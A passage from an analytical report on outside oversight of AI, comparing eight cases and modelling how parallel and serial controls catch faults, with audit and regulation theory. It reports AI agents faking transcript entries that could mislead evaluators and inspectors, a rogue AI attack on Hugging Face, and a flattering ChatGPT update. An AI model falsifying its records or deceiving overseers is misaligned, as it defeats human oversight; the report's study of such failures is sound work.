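| PIP breast implants | Law | Law, after evaluators missed the fraud | Law | Law | Over 7 years to find the fraud, 13 more to the 2023 ruling |
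| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Evaluators and the developer | Evaluators, from the developer's records | Evaluators | Nobody | 12 weeks |
| Hugging Face break-in | Law, though lawyers dispute its reach | Public (the victim), then the developer and evaluators | Evaluators in part; law is still assessing | Nobody from outside | About a week to a public notice; no ruling after nearly 5 months |
| California complaint against OpenAI | Law, which binds the developer to its own framework | Public | Nobody so far | Nobody so far | 10 months without a known case |
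| Grok's images | Law | Public | Law is still investigating | Public and law together | 11 days to the first restriction, 11 months to the EU ban |
| ChatGPT lawsuits | Law | Public (users and families), then law through discovery | Law has not yet ruled on the deaths | Law in one temporary order; otherwise the developer, under pressure | 15 months since the Raine suit |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | The developer, within the law | The developer, after an early warning from the public | An elected alderman | The same alderman | 20 months from the recipients' objection to the stop |

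The times are approximate because each is measured from a different kind of event and five of the cases are still open, but some patterns are clear. Law set the standard in six cases, although legal authorities were first to establish the facts only at PIP. Evaluators did not compel action in any case. The widest gap is in judging, because outside PIP and Amsterdam, nobody with the power to order a lasting change has reached a final decision on the main question. Companies that acted quickly, as X did with Grok and OpenAI did with its flattering update, did so before anyone had formally judged them.

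### In parallel or in series

Three smoke alarms in a house work in parallel because any one can wake the family, whereas an expense claim that needs three signatures works in series because any one manager can block it.

Suppose that the public notices 70% of serious faults, evaluators notice 60% and official inspectors 50%, and that none of them depends on the others. In parallel, a fault escapes only if all three miss it:

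Caught in parallel = 1 − (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 94%

Now suppose that the public has to notice a fault, experts then have to confirm it, and the law then has to compel a repair. With the same rates:

Corrected in series = 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%

These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which does a similar calculation for computer security, complains that everyone recommends layers "and nobody says what a layer is worth".

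The controls on Grok worked in parallel, at least for finding the fault, because victims, journalists, campaigners and regulators could all see the pictures and any of them could report the problem. At PIP, state inspectors eventually caught what the certifier had missed. Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the July break-in from opposite ends, about a week apart.

New York's hiring law works in series, with each step depending on the one before. An employer has to accept that the law covers its software, an auditor has to measure the software, somebody has to complain, and the city has to act. The ChatGPT suits also work this way. A family has to discover the conversations, find experts who can address causation, and then persuade a court. The Midas Project noticed a possible breach in California but can't take it further without the attorney general. Only Anthropic can act on the findings of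 METR's work there.

Amsterdam's controls seemed to work in parallel, since welfare recipients, expert reviewers and elected councillors could each object. The recipients did object, but the project continued because only the city's leaders could stop it. Several controls can look for faults in parallel while correcting those faults still depends on one person or office. If three independent controls together find 94% of faults and the authorities act on half of those found, 47% are corrected. Adding a fourth and fifth control would raise that to at most 50%.

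The arrangement also affects where extra effort does most good. If one of the same three rates can be raised by 20 points, the best choice in parallel is the strongest control. Raising it from 70% to 90% cuts the share of missed faults from 6% to 2%, while raising the weakest from 50% to 70% cuts it only to 3.6%. In series, it is better to improve the weakest control. Raising it from 50% to 70% lifts the share of corrected faults from 21% to about 29%, compared with 27% for raising the strongest from 70% to 90%.

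In New York, three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls never reached the right department. If real callers fared the same, at most a quarter of telephone complaints could lead to any action, however good the auditors and the city's lawyers were. Improving the helpline would therefore help more than improving the bias audits.

When controls work in parallel, the delay is only as long as that of the quickest one, but when they work in series, their delays add up. This is partly why the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in within days but still had no ruling in December.

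### When every layer reads the same records

The 94% depends on the controls failing independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this assumption can matter. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If they always failed on the same occasions, they would all fail together one time in ten, and nine of them would add no protection. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making models behave, not outside controls, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of the ways they fail.

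Outside controls on AI share an obvious weakness, which is that most of them learn the facts from the developer. Let c be the probability that the developer withholds the decisive fact, so that everyone who relies on its disclosures misses the fault. Let m be a control's overall miss rate, including those cases. When the developer does disclose the fact, the control still misses the fault at a rate of (m − c)/(1 − c). If those remaining misses are independent:

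Joint miss rate = c + (1 − c) × the product of (m − c)/(1 − c) for all the controls

With c = 0.2 and miss rates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the three fractions are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375. Their product is about 0.012, so the joint miss rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.012, or about 21%. Without the shared weakness it was 6%. (It is a coincidence that the series calculation also gave 21%.)

A fourth control that relied on the same disclosures and missed 40% of faults would bring the figure down to 20.2%, and no number of such controls could bring it below 20%. But a control with its own source of facts would halve it to about 10.5%, even if it missed half of the faults. A mediocre control with its own evidence can therefore be more useful than an excellent one that relies on the developer's disclosures. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers, which are illustrative, like the earlier ones.

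Shared failures do less harm in series. With the same individual rates, the chain would correct about 33% of faults instead of 21%, because the stages tend to fail on the same faults, so more of the others are handled successfully at every stage.

The Hugging Face investigations show how reviews can share a source. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names the security company CrowdStrike among the advisers that helped validate its findings, and says that work by METR and Redwood informed its analysis. METR also worked from files that OpenAI had collected, so agreement between METR and OpenAI is weaker evidence than it seems. Hugging Face had its own logs. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's account included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost all text.

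AI agents can also corrupt the record. METR estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts it received contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to have run one command but had actually run another. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments. It found no larger deception but could not rule one out. If an agent faked entries well, OpenAI, METR and a government inspector could all read the same false transcript and agree with each other.

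Even a frank developer can shape what outsiders see by choosing whether to take part in an evaluation. METR let any company withdraw silently from its first study of rogue agents, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), until the company had approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the report, and readers cannot know whether another joined and then withdrew. METR also held back some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. However, METR kept control of publication, because no company had a right to approve the report as a whole.

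The best-known model of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model, which the British psychologist James Reason set out in *Human error* (Reason, 2000). Each defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a short explanation from a US health agency, applies it to surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices might include a convention for marking left and right on X-rays, a rule that someone signs the correct site when the surgeon first meets the patient, and a check of that mark against the medical record in the operating room. If the record names the wrong knee, checking it again will not help, but the patient knows which knee hurts. Hugging Face, like the patient, had direct knowledge that the other checks lacked.

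Reason also distinguished between blaming the person who made the last mistake and asking what in the system allowed it. Staff let OpenAI's test continue on June 27. It is more useful to ask why their observations did not reach someone who could connect them with the signs from May than to blame the staff.

The model fits less well when someone is looking for the holes. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model and its critics, describes how it developed over about ten years from research on human error and industrial accidents. In most accidents of that kind, nobody wants the defences to fail, but PIP's staff did. The model also shows the slices side by side, as if one could not change the holes in another, though controls on AI often affect each other in this way.

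### How one control can help another

The eight cases give the strongest support to the idea that publicity triggers enforcement. Ofcom contacted X a week after the Grok feature appeared. New York's enforcement department got the names of the firms it reviewed from researchers and campaigners. The European Commission sent its formal questions to AI developers after the break-ins had become public. But publicity has been more effective at opening cases than at closing them, and it draws officials towards visually striking harms.

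Law can also provide access to information. American courts can order it through discovery, and California requires developers to publish documents. But The Midas Project's complaint showed that documents alone may not settle a dispute.

Legal access for evaluators is mostly untested. Before METR went to OpenAI, it listed what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, the list included running every model involved, seeing complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI granted only part of this. The Commission could demand more on behalf of experts it appointed, but it has not announced any appointments.

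Evaluators can in turn supply officials with facts and skills. METR already advises the Commission's AI Office and belongs to a cybersecurity task force in California. The benefit is plausible but unproven, because no regulator in the eight cases has yet publicly based an order on an evaluator's finding. A regulator also has to be able to use what it receives, as New York shows. The city overlooked most of the potential violations that state auditors found in the same companies' published audits, and the auditors called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

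Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite put such relationships at the centre of their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if the firm does not respond, and reserves drastic measures, such as withdrawing a licence, for the top. Firms listen to persuasion partly because they know harsher measures can follow. In his own summary, *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite adds that without a third party alongside the regulator and the firm, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to have the same information as the regulator, join its negotiations and be able to sue under the same law.

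The Commission has been moving up such a pyramid with OpenAI and Anthropic, from voluntary documents to formal requests and perhaps to proceedings. METR has only the lowest level, where it can persuade and criticise, and its only further threat is to leave. The public has less power than Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. The Midas Project can read OpenAI's framework but cannot sue, and rejected applicants in New York cannot sue under the bias audit law.

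One serious objection is that a regulator cannot respond to an offence it has not detected. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) note that theories of enforcement offer much guidance on what inspectors should do once they arrive, and argue that detection needs attention as a separate task. Enforcement of New York's hiring law never got past detection. Baldwin and Black also warn that where a risk is catastrophic, the regulator may have to start near the top of its scale of sanctions. This matters for the most capable AI models, because starting with a series of letters is safe only if the firm's next offence would not be catastrophic.

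Another common complaint is that the pyramid makes everything depend on the state. The legal scholar Colin Scott made this complaint but later withdrew much of it as a misreading, since Ayres and Braithwaite had given campaigners and firms a larger role than most readers noticed. The eight cases support both the complaint and the correction, because people outside government started most of what happened but few of them could force anyone to finish it.

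### How one control can weaken another

A certificate can protect a product that does not deserve it. TÜV's approval helped keep PIP's implants on sale for more than seven years after the company changed the gel. In New York, the law's wording gives employers a smaller protection. *Null Compliance* uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead of the statute's "bias audit", because the audit measures one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups. An employer can truthfully advertise a "bias-audited" tool that nobody has checked for bias against older or disabled applicants.

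Yet the New York employers that paid for an audit and never posted it seem to have expected it to help their opponents. New York's audits publish the measurements and have no pass mark. A certificate is therefore most likely to protect its holder when it records a pass and keeps the measurements private.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made a broader criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often check an organisation's internal controls rather than the work those controls are supposed to govern. The organisation learns to produce the records that auditors like, and everyone else is reassured by an inspection that may not have examined anything important. PIP fits this description closely, and so would a company that earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without letting anyone test its models.

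The criticism can be applied too broadly. Auditors of accounts, hospitals and chimneys do very different things, and some of them measure the object itself. In Gujarat, a better-designed audit produced more accurate readings and less pollution. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report was also more than a ritual, since METR publicly rejected the company's argument while accepting its conclusion on other grounds. Other critics asked how the effects that Power described persist and change. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers with a model of the audit trail, in which keeping records for a future inspector gradually shapes the organisation. On that account, keeping detailed records for an auditor might make a developer more careful, or might only improve its record-keeping.

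The people who run one control may also become less careful because another exists. Suppose one checker catches 80% of faults. Adding a second who is equally good and works independently would cut the share that escapes from 20% to 4%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 50%, 25% of faults escape, which is worse than having the first checker alone. The pair does better than that one checker only if each catches more than about 55%.

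The cases hint at this but do not prove it. French inspectors might have visited PIP years earlier without a certifier to rely on, but the court rulings dealt with TÜV's duties, not that question. In Amsterdam, three reviewers approved the welfare model, and each may have felt somewhat reassured by the others. New York's department relied largely on complaints to detect violations, although, according to a Comptroller's release reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often did not know that AI tools had screened them.

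Congress may do the same thing on purpose through the FRONTIER Act, which would add a federal check on the largest developers and remove several state ones. Whether that is a loss depends on how independent the state checks are. If California and New York both read the same safety framework from the same company, removing one of those checks loses little oversight. If a state ever sent in its own inspectors, their inspections would be much harder to replace.

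### What well-documented cases leave out

All eight cases are well documented, which makes outside control look more effective than it is. People can only document a fault that someone has found or at least suspected, so the cases leave out any fault that all three kinds of control missed.

The shared-records example shows how large the distortion could be. Its three controls catch 70%, 60% and 50% of all faults, and together they catch about 79%. A researcher who could study only that 79% would overestimate every control, putting their catch rates at 89%, 76% and 63%. The figures would leave out the faults that the developer had hidden from everyone.

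The public record may also leave out successes that happened in private. An evaluator might have persuaded a company to delay a dangerous model, or a firm might have dropped a plan because its lawyers feared a lawsuit. These gaps probably make evaluators and legal deterrence look weaker than they are. Public scrutiny is more visible because journalists and campaigners publish what they do.

The eight cases are not independent evidence, because OpenAI is the developer in three of them and METR is the evaluator in two. All eight come from Europe or the United States, where reporters can publish, courts will hear a claim against a large company, and some public bodies release their files. PIP made breast implants, which don't change during testing the way an AI system might. The cases can show that a type of failure is possible, as PIP does for audits limited to paperwork, but they can't show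 how common it is.

Estimating that would require checking randomly chosen AI systems that are not under suspicion. The researchers in Gujarat checked chimneys this way, and Amsterdam planned to do the same with welfare applications. No regulator in these cases is known to have tried it with AI developers.
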